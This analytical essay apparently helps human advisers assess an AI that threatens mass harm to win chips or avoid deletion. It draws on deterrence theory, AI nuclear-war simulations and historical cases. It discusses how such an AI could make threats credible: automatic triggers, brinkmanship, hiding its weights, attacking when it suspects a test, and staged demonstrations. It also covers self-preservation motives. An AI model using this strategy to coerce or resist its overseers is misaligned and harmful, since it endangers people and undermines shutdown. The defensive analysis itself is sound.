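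*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do. Then, without seeing the other's choice, each chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

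Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back off. Payne looked at 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. They de-escalated 18% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of fighting, although an appendix to the paper gives 4 cases in 28, or 14%. Models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that," and opponents de-escalated after 27% of those. That figure mostly reflects GPT-5.2, which made 241 of the threats.

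Even these low rates overstate how often coercion succeeded. Payne counts an opponent as de-escalating if it chose a less violent action than before, so a model that went from nuclear strikes to conventional bombing would count. Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. By Sechser's standard of full compliance, few if any of the threats would count as successes.

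The rules of the game explain much of this. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Because one side's gain was always the other's loss, a model that gave way would lose ground no matter what its opponent promised. The instructions also stated that leaders who backed down would lose their allies or their global standing, and in some scenarios that defeat would destroy their government. In terms of the concession test, Payne's design made C large and left a threatener almost no way to give a believable assurance. It probably also weakened D, because a nuclear attack in a game kills nobody.

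RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* (2026) describes AI crisis simulations in which stalemates, pauses and bargaining were more common than decisive victories. By contrast, every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, which is another reason to suspect that his results depend heavily on his rules.

Payne's finding about deadlines may be the most relevant to an ultimatum. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game it played against the other two models, but won 75% of its games that had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. Still, an AI that expected people to shut it down on a certain date would be in a similar position, and its earlier restraint might be a poor guide to what it would do.

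Payne's simulation is weak evidence about how people would respond to an AI, because both sides were AI models. In an earlier experiment, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Payne's results may be more relevant to whether an AI would yield to a threat from humanity.

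Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, and nobody seems to have directly replicated his tournament with them yet. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates frontier models in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English and examines whether models show more restraint in other languages. Until someone repeats the tournament with different scoring and current models, an adviser should not treat 25% as a general rate at which AI models back down.

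### Adjusting the rate for an AI

In the historical counts, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded between 18% and 30% of the time, so 20% is a reasonable starting point for the chance that a target gives in to a compellent demand backed by a devastating weapon. A threat counts as a failure if the target refuses, even if the challenger then carries it out. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990 and Afghanistan refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders in 2001, and the United States went to war with both. The success rate is therefore little evidence about q, the chance that the harm follows a refusal, and it doesn't justify calling the AI's bluff.

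Several features of the AI case should raise the estimate:

- An AI facing deletion would have more at stake than any of the nuclear-armed challengers whose failures Sechser and Fuhrmann list. It would also have less reason to worry about sanctions or isolation.
- It would have no army, so people could not expect it to fall back on something milder. Downes and Glaser think nuclear threats lose credibility when a challenger has a cheap conventional alternative.
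- Its weapon might come as a complete surprise, as the atomic bomb did to Japan. People would have had no chance to avoid the dispute.
- The harm could be far greater than in most of the recorded cases, which would matter if people believed the threat.

Other features should lower it:

- The AI could not seize what it wanted if people refused, which is the first of Sechser and Fuhrmann's two conditions for an effective threat.
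- Carrying out the threat could destroy the AI itself. A state that used nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear country would face heavy costs, but seldom the end of its own existence.
- It would have less to show. The United States had already destroyed a city when it threatened Japan, and in 1962 and 1969 the challengers had large forces that they could visibly prepare. Shows of force go along with success in Sechser's data too.
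- It might ask for too much. China only had to agree to talks, and Khrushchev got something in return for his missiles. Japan gave up far more, but it was already losing the war.

Suppose an AI demands 50,000 chips, and an adviser starts with a 20% chance that the demand succeeds, or odds of 1 to 4. If the adviser thinks these features together triple the odds, the chance rises to about 43% (3 to 4). If the features instead cut the odds to a third, the chance falls to about 8% (1 to 12). The factor of three is only illustrative, and nothing in the historical record can determine the right adjustment. An adviser could narrow the range by learning whether the weapon exists, how badly the AI needs people and whether it would settle for less.

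## Whether the AI would carry out its threat

Even an AI that had a devastating weapon might be bluffing. An adviser has to estimate q, the chance that the harm follows if people refuse its demand, from what the AI would gain and lose by acting. The main reason to think q is low is that mass death would remove the people who run the AI's power stations, make its chips and repair its servers.

### The AI's need for people

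In an essay, the research group AI Impacts argues that a superintelligence would destroy itself if it killed everyone at once. Data centers draw power from a grid that needs staff and a steady supply of replacement parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the knowledge involved isn't written down. Engineers learn it from other engineers, and competitors have found it hard to copy.

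Robots could in theory do this work, but AI Impacts argues that being physically able to do it is different from having the skills, since most people have hands and couldn't run a chip factory. An AI would have to practice first to be confident that it could manage alone, and people would notice an AI making chips or running a power grid much more easily than they could detect a hidden motive.

One reader objected that the essay overlooks partial solutions an AI would find if it really tried. For example, an AI that needed only a small fraction of its chips could keep the rest as spares. But spare chips are useless without electricity, and an unstaffed grid would probably fail long before the chips did.

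The weapon considered here might kill a large share of humanity but leave many skilled workers alive, and the AI would still have to get them to work for it. AI Impacts thinks an AI would struggle to force or persuade so many people in so many places. An attack would make this harder, because the AI would have used its only weapon and have little left to threaten the survivors with, and many of them would want to destroy it.

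The argument also assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. An AI that wanted to finish something within a year would have little reason to worry about chips wearing out in six years, although it would still need power for that year.

Forecasters disagree about how long AIs will need people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI population as one that could maintain itself and keep growing if a plague killed all humans. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, judged this plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thought it could take 50 years or longer, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, a short summary of his debate with Cotra.

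Even an AI that needs people might attack if it expected to be destroyed anyway. Suppose an AI cares only about surviving, so it would attack only if that gave it a better chance of survival than holding back. Suppose also that its chance of surviving an attack is 10%. If people refused its demand but left the servers running, its chance if it held back might be 60%, and it would hold back. If they refused and began deleting every copy they could find, that chance might be 5%, and it would attack. The AI's dependence on people is therefore a good reason to doubt a threat made to get more chips, but a much weaker reason to doubt one made to prevent its deletion.

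### Making a costly threat believable

A threatener that would regret carrying out its threat can try to make itself unable to back down, which strategists call tying one's hands. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one of them visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

Political leaders can commit themselves to a threat by making it in public, because backing down would then damage their reputation and lose them support at home. An AI has no voters, but it might instead retrain itself to have the goal of punishing refusal, which no leader can do. People would have to know that it had done this, however, and it could probably change its goals back.

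A leader can also hand the decision to a machine. The Soviet Union came close to this with its Dead Hand system. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a bunker the authority to launch, so a person still made the final decision.

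In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether a fully automatic system would make a nuclear threat more believable. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version President Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other a computer would launch automatically. The table shows the effect of automation.

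| Respondents | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened | Support for intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 points lower |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin would decide. The second study was a harder test, because Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The members of Parliament read both versions in random order.

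In the first study, automation also raised people's estimate of the chance that Russia would launch by mistake, even if NATO stayed out, by more than 13 points. In the terms of the concession test, q rose by about 12 points and a by about 13. The gap between them did not grow, so under the test these people had no new reason to back down, yet they became more willing to. Members of Parliament also became more willing to back down, although their estimates of both risks stayed about the same. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of those estimates when a computer was in control, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to justify to the public. An AI might therefore gain something from an automatic trigger even if nobody thought it made an attack more likely.

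An AI that wants to survive cares whether launching a weapon is suicidal, so it is in Putin's position rather than the computer's. The theory behind the experiment, that a computer does not care, applies to a simple trigger. To make its threat credible, the AI would need a separate device that it could not stop, and its own existence would depend on that device never making a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on, but an automatic trigger would have no person to make that judgment.

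A threatener may also carry out one threat so that people believe the next. An AI with a single weapon would gain little from this, because using the weapon would leave it nothing to threaten with. It might still want people to believe threats made by other AIs or by other copies of itself.

Restraint in small disputes is poor evidence of what an AI would do in a large one. In the simulated nuclear crises described earlier, Payne compared what each model announced with what it did. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time when it chose low-level actions, but it went further than it had announced 70% of the time when it chose mid-level actions. Its opponents had access to this record and still failed to adapt.

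Finally, an AI could try to seem irrational, so that people believe it might do something ruinous. Gemini 3 Flash tried this in Payne's games, and in one it reasoned that "my reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it won 4 of its 12 games against the other models, the worst record of the three. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini may partly have been following them. Outside a game, an AI that had patiently and secretly acquired a weapon would have trouble seeming irrational. If it did seem irrational, people would have less reason to trust its promise of restraint.

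### Showing the code or the weights

An AI could try to prove that it means a threat by offering to show people its program, which a person can't do with their mind. If the program plainly contained the instruction "attack if refused", that might seem to prove that the AI would carry out its threat.

The code of a simple trigger would be the easiest to read, but people would also need to know that the trigger was connected to the weapon and that the AI could not override it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that a state would be very unlikely to share the source code of an automated launch system, because its enemy might find a weakness in it. An AI would face the same problem, since code detailed enough to convince people might also help them disable the trigger. If automation makes threats more effective, both states and an AI would also have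 an incentive to claim falsely that they had automated theirs.

Showing people the AI's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, would prove less. Nobody can yet reliably predict from a large model's weights what it would do in a crisis. Its behavior also depends on its instructions and on what it has recently seen. And people could not be sure that the file they received was the model controlling the weapon.

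People could run a copy of the model and simulate refusing its demands, but the result would be hard to interpret. Safety researchers usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognizes a test. This AI would have the opposite incentive. If it suspected a simulation, it could attack without facing any consequences and so make its threat look real. A copy that held back would be more informative than one that attacked, because the AI would want to avoid that result. This gives a bluffing AI a strong reason to keep people from getting its weights.

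An AI's refusal to show its program is only weak evidence that it is bluffing. An AI that meant its threat would also want to hide its weaknesses, and might not want to give people a copy to experiment on.

### Leaving the outcome to chance

A threatener that would never deliberately choose disaster can still threaten to create a risk of it. Schelling (1980) gave a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, to this strategy, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance" and which is usually called brinkmanship. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, describe it as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control." The threatener arranges things so that refusal might lead to disaster even though nobody would choose it. This makes the threat smaller and more believable than a threat of certain disaster.

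Whether this works depends on how much risk each side will accept. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike the state would accept to prevail. Resolve is higher when winning is worth more and lower when the disaster would be worse.

The same idea gives a limit for each side here. Let r be the total risk of disaster if neither side gives way. The concession test gives the limit for people. With r in place of q, and with a at zero for now, they stand firm as long as

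r < C/D

For the AI, let B be its gain from winning and K its loss from disaster, both compared with backing down. If it stands firm, it has a chance 1 − r of gaining B and a chance r of losing K. It stands firm as long as (1 − r)B is greater than rK. Adding rB to both sides gives B > r(B + K), or

r < B/(B + K)

The AI therefore needs the risk to be above C/D, so that people give in, and below B/(B + K), so that it doesn't give in itself. The numbers below are illustrative, and C/D is 0.3 throughout.

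| The AI's position | B | K | AI's limit, B/(B + K) | Risks that would work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on people | 20 | 80 | 0.2 | None |
| Could mostly manage without them | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Faces deletion if it backs down | 80 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.3 to 0.89 |

In the top row, any risk large enough to frighten people into conceding is more than the AI will accept. K falls as the AI becomes less dependent on people, and each robot factory or automated power station they let it build lowers K a little further. Once K drops below about 47, the AI's limit rises above 0.3, and it will accept a risk large enough to make people concede. Its threat is then more credible, even with the same weapon and demand, because it has less to lose.

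The bottom row shows that an AI's threat can also become more credible without the AI becoming more independent. If backing down means deletion, the AI gains a great deal by winning and loses little more in a disaster than it would by backing down.

These limits assume that people trust the AI to hold back if they concede. If there is a chance *a* that the harm follows even after they concede, the risk has to exceed C/D + *a*. With *a* at 0.2, the lower limit in the middle row rises to 0.5 and no level of risk will work. An AI that can manage without people also has less reason to spare them after they concede. So although independence makes the AI's threat more believable, it doesn't necessarily make people more likely to give in.

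An AI with one weapon that does all its harm at once would also find it hard to create a moderate risk. It could set a device to attack with some fixed probability, but people would have to believe the stated figure. In the Cuban missile crisis, much of the risk came from large organizations acting under pressure. On Saturday, October 27, 1962, a missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, and Cuban gunners fired on other American aircraft. American officials were planning an air strike for early the next week. The Soviet leadership had twice drafted orders allowing its commander in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion, and canceled them both times. On October 25 it had decided to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade, but Washington didn't know this. Dixit and colleagues built a model of the crisis using numbers consistent with the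 participants' estimates, and called the resulting risks "frighteningly high."

An AI acting alone has no nervous gunners or local commanders, so less could go wrong on its side. People could still create a lot of risk, for instance if one government bombed a data center while others were negotiating. If the AI had set up an automatic response to an attack, an ordinary power cut might trigger it.

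The risk also builds up, so a 5% daily risk becomes about 30% over a week and 51% over two weeks. Anyone who decides one day at a time whether to hold out will compare C/D with 5% and keep going. An adviser should compare C/D with the total risk over the time the standoff is likely to continue.

Powell shows that if both sides knew which was more resolved, the less resolved side would give way at the start and there would be no crisis. Standoffs happen when each side thinks it may outlast the other. People could only guess at B and K, which gives the AI a reason to exaggerate how well it could manage without people.

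If protecting people from the weapon reduced D from 100 to 60 while C stayed at 30, C/D would rise to 0.5, and no risk would work in the middle row. But people with partial protection might also hold out longer against an AI and end up running a greater risk. Powell similarly concluded that American missile defenses would probably make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely unless they were extremely effective, because the country would press its interests harder in a crisis.

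### Putting a number on q

An adviser can estimate q by listing the situations the AI might be in and judging how likely each is and how likely the harm would be in each. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the weapon exists and works. Any doubt about that would lower q.

| The AI's situation after a refusal | Chance of this situation | Chance of the harm | Contribution to q |
|---|---|---|---|
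| It expects to keep running and needs people | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| It expects people to delete it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| It has set a trigger that it can't stop | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| It doesn't care whether it survives | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.27 |

Here q is 0.27. If C/D is 0.3, people should refuse even if they fully trust the AI to keep its promise. Most of the danger comes from the less likely situations, so an adviser who considered only the most likely one would put q at 0.05, which is far too low.

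Suppose instead that the AI has robots that could keep its servers and power supply running. The chance of harm in the top row might then rise from 0.05 to 0.3, which would raise *q* to 0.42. People who weighed only expected loss would now concede if they thought *a* was below 0.12.

The way people refuse also affects q. If they refused the original AI's demand but convincingly said they would leave its servers running, the chance that it expected deletion might fall from 0.2 to 0.05, with the other 0.15 moving to the top row. That would lower q from 0.27 to about 0.20.

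## How the AI could prove it has the weapon

An AI's threats would fail if people thought its weapon was imaginary, even if the AI was fully prepared to attack. It would have to prove that the weapon existed, but people would also learn something about the weapon from any proof. They could use that information to protect themselves, or to search for the weapon and anyone who had helped make it.

### Why a claim proves little

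*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rival governments can't simply tell each other how strong they are. Each knows things about its own capabilities and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to misrepresent them. A government may get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so its rivals have reason to doubt it even when it is telling the truth.

An AI without a weapon could send the same ultimatum as an AI that has one, so the ultimatum alone wouldn't prove that the AI has the weapon. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects AIs and people to be especially likely to misjudge each other's strength, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and a war between them would involve new kinds of weapons. People can estimate the size of a foreign army from satellite photographs, but they would have no similar way to assess a weapon that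 nobody had seen before.

More detail about the weapon would make the AI's claim more convincing, but it could also help people defeat the threat, as revealing the code of an automatic trigger could. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) describes this problem for cyberattacks, which often depend on a flaw the victim doesn't know about. If the attacker gives enough detail to convince the victim, the victim also learns what to fix, but without that detail the threat looks like a bluff. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it relied on within weeks of its discovery.

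Nuclear weapons, by contrast, lose little of their power when they are revealed. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases, because its enemies could do little with the information. Even if they had shot down most of the missiles, one that got through could have killed millions of people. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness helped keep the peace, since each side could see roughly how much damage a war would do.

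If people couldn't stop the AI's weapon even when they knew exactly what it was, an AI that really had the weapon would lose little by proving it, and a refusal would suggest a bluff. If they could stop it, even an AI with a real weapon would want to keep the details secret. Having only one weapon makes disclosure riskier in either case. The Soviet Union could show a few of its missiles at little risk because it had many, some of them on submarines.

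### When states reveal secret weapons

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks it with nuclear weapons. The machine deters nobody, because the Soviet leaders haven't announced it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce a real problem with weapons and methods that work only while they are secret. In the 1960s, for example, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make them harder to find. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover even part of its tracking ability.

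They suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret capability should ask whether it has a substitute for that capability and how easily the adversary could respond. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that the Soviet account was false. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. But it apparently told nobody about its program to disrupt Soviet military command systems, and the Soviet Union could have countered that program fairly easily.

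By this reasoning, an AI with no substitute for its weapon should usually hide it. It might still reveal the weapon if it expected governments to take years to respond.

The AI might also be able to show what the weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviet Union see that stealth worked and allegedly fed Soviet spies false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union had built a system to counter stealth. Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have often found ways to reveal their strength convincingly without losing much by it. If so, the dilemma is less severe than it looks, although an AI with a new kind of weapon would lack the centuries of practice that armies have had.

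In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that scholars have overestimated how often states prefer secrecy, because a state in a long peacetime rivalry can gain enough politically by revealing a capability to justify giving up some military advantage. An AI about to be shut down would not be in a long rivalry, but it might still reveal more than a state would, because it would have less reason to protect a weapon it might never get another chance to use.

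### Shows of force between states

Threats between states seem to succeed more often when the challenger shows its strength. In Sechser's data, challengers mobilized troops or held conspicuous maneuvers in 162 of the 210 episodes, and their targets complied fully in 81 of those (50%). When challengers did neither, targets complied fully in only 6 of 48 episodes (12.5%).

This doesn't prove that the shows of force caused the successes, and Sechser himself warns that simple comparisons like this can't replace an analysis that accounts for other factors. A state that cares a lot about a dispute is more likely to mobilize its army, and its target may give in because it can tell how much the state cares. The bluffers in the data would also have had less reason to pay to move an army. Mobilizing also makes an army readier to fight, so a target may be yielding to the stronger army rather than to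 the signal. One bias probably works in the other direction, because a target that gives in immediately leaves the challenger no reason to mobilize, which adds successes to the group without a show of force.

Even if the effect is real, it applies only loosely to an AI, which would first have to show that it had a weapon.

An adviser can learn more from the absence of a show of force than from its presence. Most threats in the data came with one, so the overall success rate of 41% mostly describes threats backed by a show of force. An adviser might start by giving a demand a 20% chance of success. If shows of force matter as much for an AI as they seem to in these data, seeing one would raise that estimate only to about 26%, while its absence would lower it to about 5%.

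### The 1945 debate over a demonstration

In the spring of 1945 the United States had to decide how to reveal the atomic bomb, which few people outside the project knew about. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, chaired the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on using the bomb. On May 31 the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested to the committee that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender.

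The committee rejected the idea. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, members feared that the bomb might fail to explode, or that Japan might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. They also feared losing the shock of a surprise attack. Stimson (1947) adds in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* that the planned test in New Mexico could not prove that a bomb dropped from a plane would work. In his view, nothing would have hurt the effort to obtain a surrender more than a warning or demonstration followed by a dud. The United States also had so few bombs that it had none "to waste."

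On June 11 a group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory issued *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations. Their main aim was an international agreement to control nuclear weapons, and they thought other countries would trust the United States more if it could say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." They didn't rule out a later attack on Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

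The report also contains an argument against any early demonstration. If countries failed to agree on controls, the arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after" the bomb's first appearance. Until then, other governments would have to guess whether such a bomb could work. Franck's group estimated that rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight to ten to draw level.

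On June 16, four senior physicists who advised the committee replied in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war." The committee agreed on June 21. The United States never tried a demonstration, so nobody can know whether one would have worked. Stimson was defending his own decision when he published his account.

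Most of the committee's worries would be more serious for an AI. The United States had few bombs but was making more, whereas an AI might have only one weapon, which a demonstration would use up. A failed demonstration would be worse for the AI than silence, because people who had thought the weapon might be real would have evidence that it wasn't. And if the AI announced a time and place, people could prepare to interfere or to trace what happened.

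But the committee's objections don't address another advantage the Chicago scientists identified, which is that a harmless demonstration shows restraint as well as power. It could therefore make people more confident that the AI would spare them if they complied.

### Ways an AI could offer proof

A harmless demonstration would prove that something works at least once and on a small scale, but not that the AI could use it against millions of people. It would also give scientists something to study. An impostor could stage an impressive event by other means, or demonstrate a real but much weaker weapon. Appearances can mislead even experienced observers. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recounts the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their missiles and antennas on deck. The American ships were better,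 but kept their missiles inside the hull.

A small real attack would be more convincing, because it would show that the AI was willing to kill. It would also damage the AI's position the most, because investigators would have evidence to examine and people would be angrier and less inclined to believe a promise of restraint. It still might not prove that the AI could attack on a much larger scale. An impostor could also claim responsibility for an accident or somebody else's attack. Requiring the sender to describe the event in advance would make this harder, but would also give people a chance to prevent the attack.

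The AI could instead show its evidence privately to a few experts. This would let a government give in without public humiliation, an advantage that Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, see in private cyber threats. But the experts best able to judge the weapon would probably also be the ones a government would ask to design defenses against it. Everyone else would have to take their word for it. Green and Long describe American war games in which players are told only that certain secret weapons exist and will work, which one participant called "magic pixie dust." A president deciding whether to give in to an AI could be in a similar position. An impostor might show the experts a plausible design taken from someone else's research, and they could confirm that such a weapon was possible but not that anyone had built it.

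An AI could also point to its past achievements. If it had already solved problems that human scientists could not, people would more readily believe that it could develop a new weapon. This record gives away nothing about the weapon, but it shows only that the AI might be able to make one. An impostor could use this record by claiming to be a well-known model, or a person could have the real model write the message.

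Neuman and Poznansky suggest a way for states to show their skill in cyberspace without attacking. A state privately tells its rival about a flaw in the rival's own systems, which the rival can then fix. Giving up a valuable secret suggests that the state has others at least as good. The method works only for a state with several such secrets, and revealing one may expose the rest. An AI could prove this way that it was a skilled hacker, but that would be weak evidence that it had an entirely different weapon.

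### The trade-off in numbers

The gain from proving the weapon can be weighed against the loss from warning people about it. Let w be the chance, in people's judgment, that the weapon exists and works, and let e be the chance that the AI would use a working weapon if they refused. Then

q = w × e

The numbers are illustrative. As before, C is 30 and D is 100. Let e be 0.8, and suppose people fully trust the AI to spare them if they concede, so *a* is 0.

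If the AI offers no proof, w might be 0.2. Then q is 0.16 and the expected harm from refusing is 16. People refuse, because conceding would leave them 30 worse off.

A successful demonstration might raise w to 0.95. Then q is 0.76 and the expected harm is 76, so people would concede if nothing else changed. But after the demonstration, they know what to defend against. If their defenses reduce D by a share m, the expected harm is 76 × (1 − m). With m at 0.6 it is 30.4, which is barely enough to make them concede. Once m passes about 0.605, the expected harm falls below 30 and the threat fails.

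With these numbers and no defenses, the AI only has to raise w above 0.375, so it doesn't need to convince people completely. The table shows how much protection people could have at each level of belief before the threat stopped working.

| w | Expected harm from refusing, before defenses | Largest cut in D before the threat fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | The threat already fails |
| 0.4 | 32 | 6% |
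| 0.6 | 48 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 64 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 76 | 60.5% |

Partial proof is therefore attractive to the AI only if it reveals very little. An AI that raised w to 0.4 with a few hints would lose its leverage if those hints let people reduce the harm by just 7%.

Finding the weapon would lower the expected harm to people, as would protecting themselves from it. Suppose that after the demonstration they have a 30% chance of finding and disabling the weapon before the AI can use it, and that their defenses would reduce the harm by 45%. The search alone would lower the expected harm from 76 to about 53, and the defenses alone to about 42. Together they would lower it to about 29, and the threat would fail.

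A demonstration would also prompt people to build defenses, which would gradually weaken the threat. If people could reduce the harm by another 5 percentage points each week, the threat would last about twelve weeks. That would be long enough to demand chips within sixty days, but not to secure years of undisturbed operation. The AI would therefore have a reason to demonstrate late and set a short deadline, and people would have a reason to delay.

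People could also overestimate how well protected they are. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can reveal just enough about a weapon to make its rivals spend money on defenses against something they only partly understand. An AI could do the same by staging a demonstration that led people to build the wrong defenses. They would think m was 0.7 when it was really 0.1, and might resist a threat they would otherwise have given in to. The deception would then backfire on the AI, but people would suffer too.

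A demonstration that killed people would also run into the assurance dilemma, because it would raise *a* as well as *w*. If it led people to think there was a 20% chance that the AI would attack even after they conceded, the threat would fail once defenses reduced the harm by about 46%, instead of 60.5%.

### Hoaxes and impostors

The sender of an ultimatum might be an AI with no weapon, or a person pretending to be an AI. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that vague threats let weak actors pass for strong ones. An impostor therefore benefits when actors that do have a weapon keep the details secret, because its own silence then looks normal.

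Proof is more convincing the harder it is to fake. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 100 senders claim to have such a weapon and 20 of them do, so w starts at 0.2. All 20 can pass some test. If 8 of the 80 impostors can also pass it, then 20 of the 28 senders who pass are genuine, and w rises to about 0.71. For w to reach 0.95, only about 1 of the 80 impostors could be able to pass. But even a test that 33 of them could pass would raise w slightly above 0.375, which is enough for the threat to work if people have no defenses. An adviser who accepts weak evidence could therefore recommend a concession to someone who has no weapon.

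An AI that refuses to give proof may still have the weapon, because the proof could make the weapon less effective. Gartzke and Lindsay note that Japan could not have warned the United States about Pearl Harbor to get concessions, because the American fleet would have dispersed and the attack would have lost much of its effect. Suppose that half of the 20 genuine senders refuse a test for similar reasons, and that none of the 80 impostors can pass it. Then 90 senders give no proof, and 10 of them have the weapon. A lack of proof therefore lowers w, the probability that a sender has the weapon, from 0.2 to about 0.11.

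The AI might also be sincere but mistaken. Holmes warns that a weapon kept completely secret and never practiced with may perform badly or not work at all. An AI that had never tested its weapon might still be certain that it worked. Reading the AI's mind would then reveal only that certainty, so people would still need evidence about the weapon itself.

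## Whether the AI would keep its side of a deal

Even if people were certain that the AI had the weapon and would use it, they might do better to refuse its demand, because giving in helps only if it ends the danger. The AI might attack anyway, or it might leave people alone for a few months and then ask for more.

In the concession test, *a* already accounts for an attack after a concession. Repeated demands, by contrast, increase the expected loss from conceding. In an illustrative case, refusing has an expected loss of 40 and conceding has a loss of 10, so people who trusted the AI completely would concede. But if they thought each concession had an 80% chance of leading to another demand of the same size, conceding every time would have an expected loss of 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50. Conceding once and refusing the next demand would have an expected loss of 10 + 0.8 × 40, or 42. Refusing at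 the start would then have the smallest expected loss, although the weapon and the first demand are the same.

Distrust of this kind may explain why a ransomware attack in May 2017 earned so little. Hackers linked to North Korea used a virus called WannaCry to lock the files on 230,000 computers, and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock each one. After a week, only about 300 victims had paid. Pauly (2025) says in *The Art of Coercion* that so few paid because the hackers gave victims no reason to expect their files back. But some victims probably refused because they had backups or didn't think their files were worth $300.

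### What makes a promise of restraint believable

In their survey about an imaginary dispute with China, Cebul and colleagues also measured how much power and past behavior matter. The only past behavior described was China's handling of an earlier agreement with Vietnam. Some of the 1,028 respondents read that China had kept the agreement, and others read that it had later pressed Vietnam for more.

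On five-point scales, greater Chinese power raised belief in the threat by about 0.45 points and lowered belief in the promise by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised belief in the promise by about 0.35 points, hardly changed belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

Greater power still helped China on balance. The typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so more power could still raise *q* a lot. Cebul and colleagues suggest that power could hurt a coercer whose threats people already believe, because it would add little to *q* while still raising *a*. An AI that had proved it had a devastating weapon would be closer to being such a coercer than China was in the survey.

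### Libya's deal and what became of it

A target that complies may still be punished, even if the coercer means to keep its word. Pauly gives three reasons. The coercer may back several demands with the same punishment, so the target still faces it after meeting one of them. Someone else may punish the target regardless of what the coercer promised. And a concession may reveal something that makes the coercer want more. All three problems arose when the United States and Britain pressed Libya to give up its nuclear weapons program.

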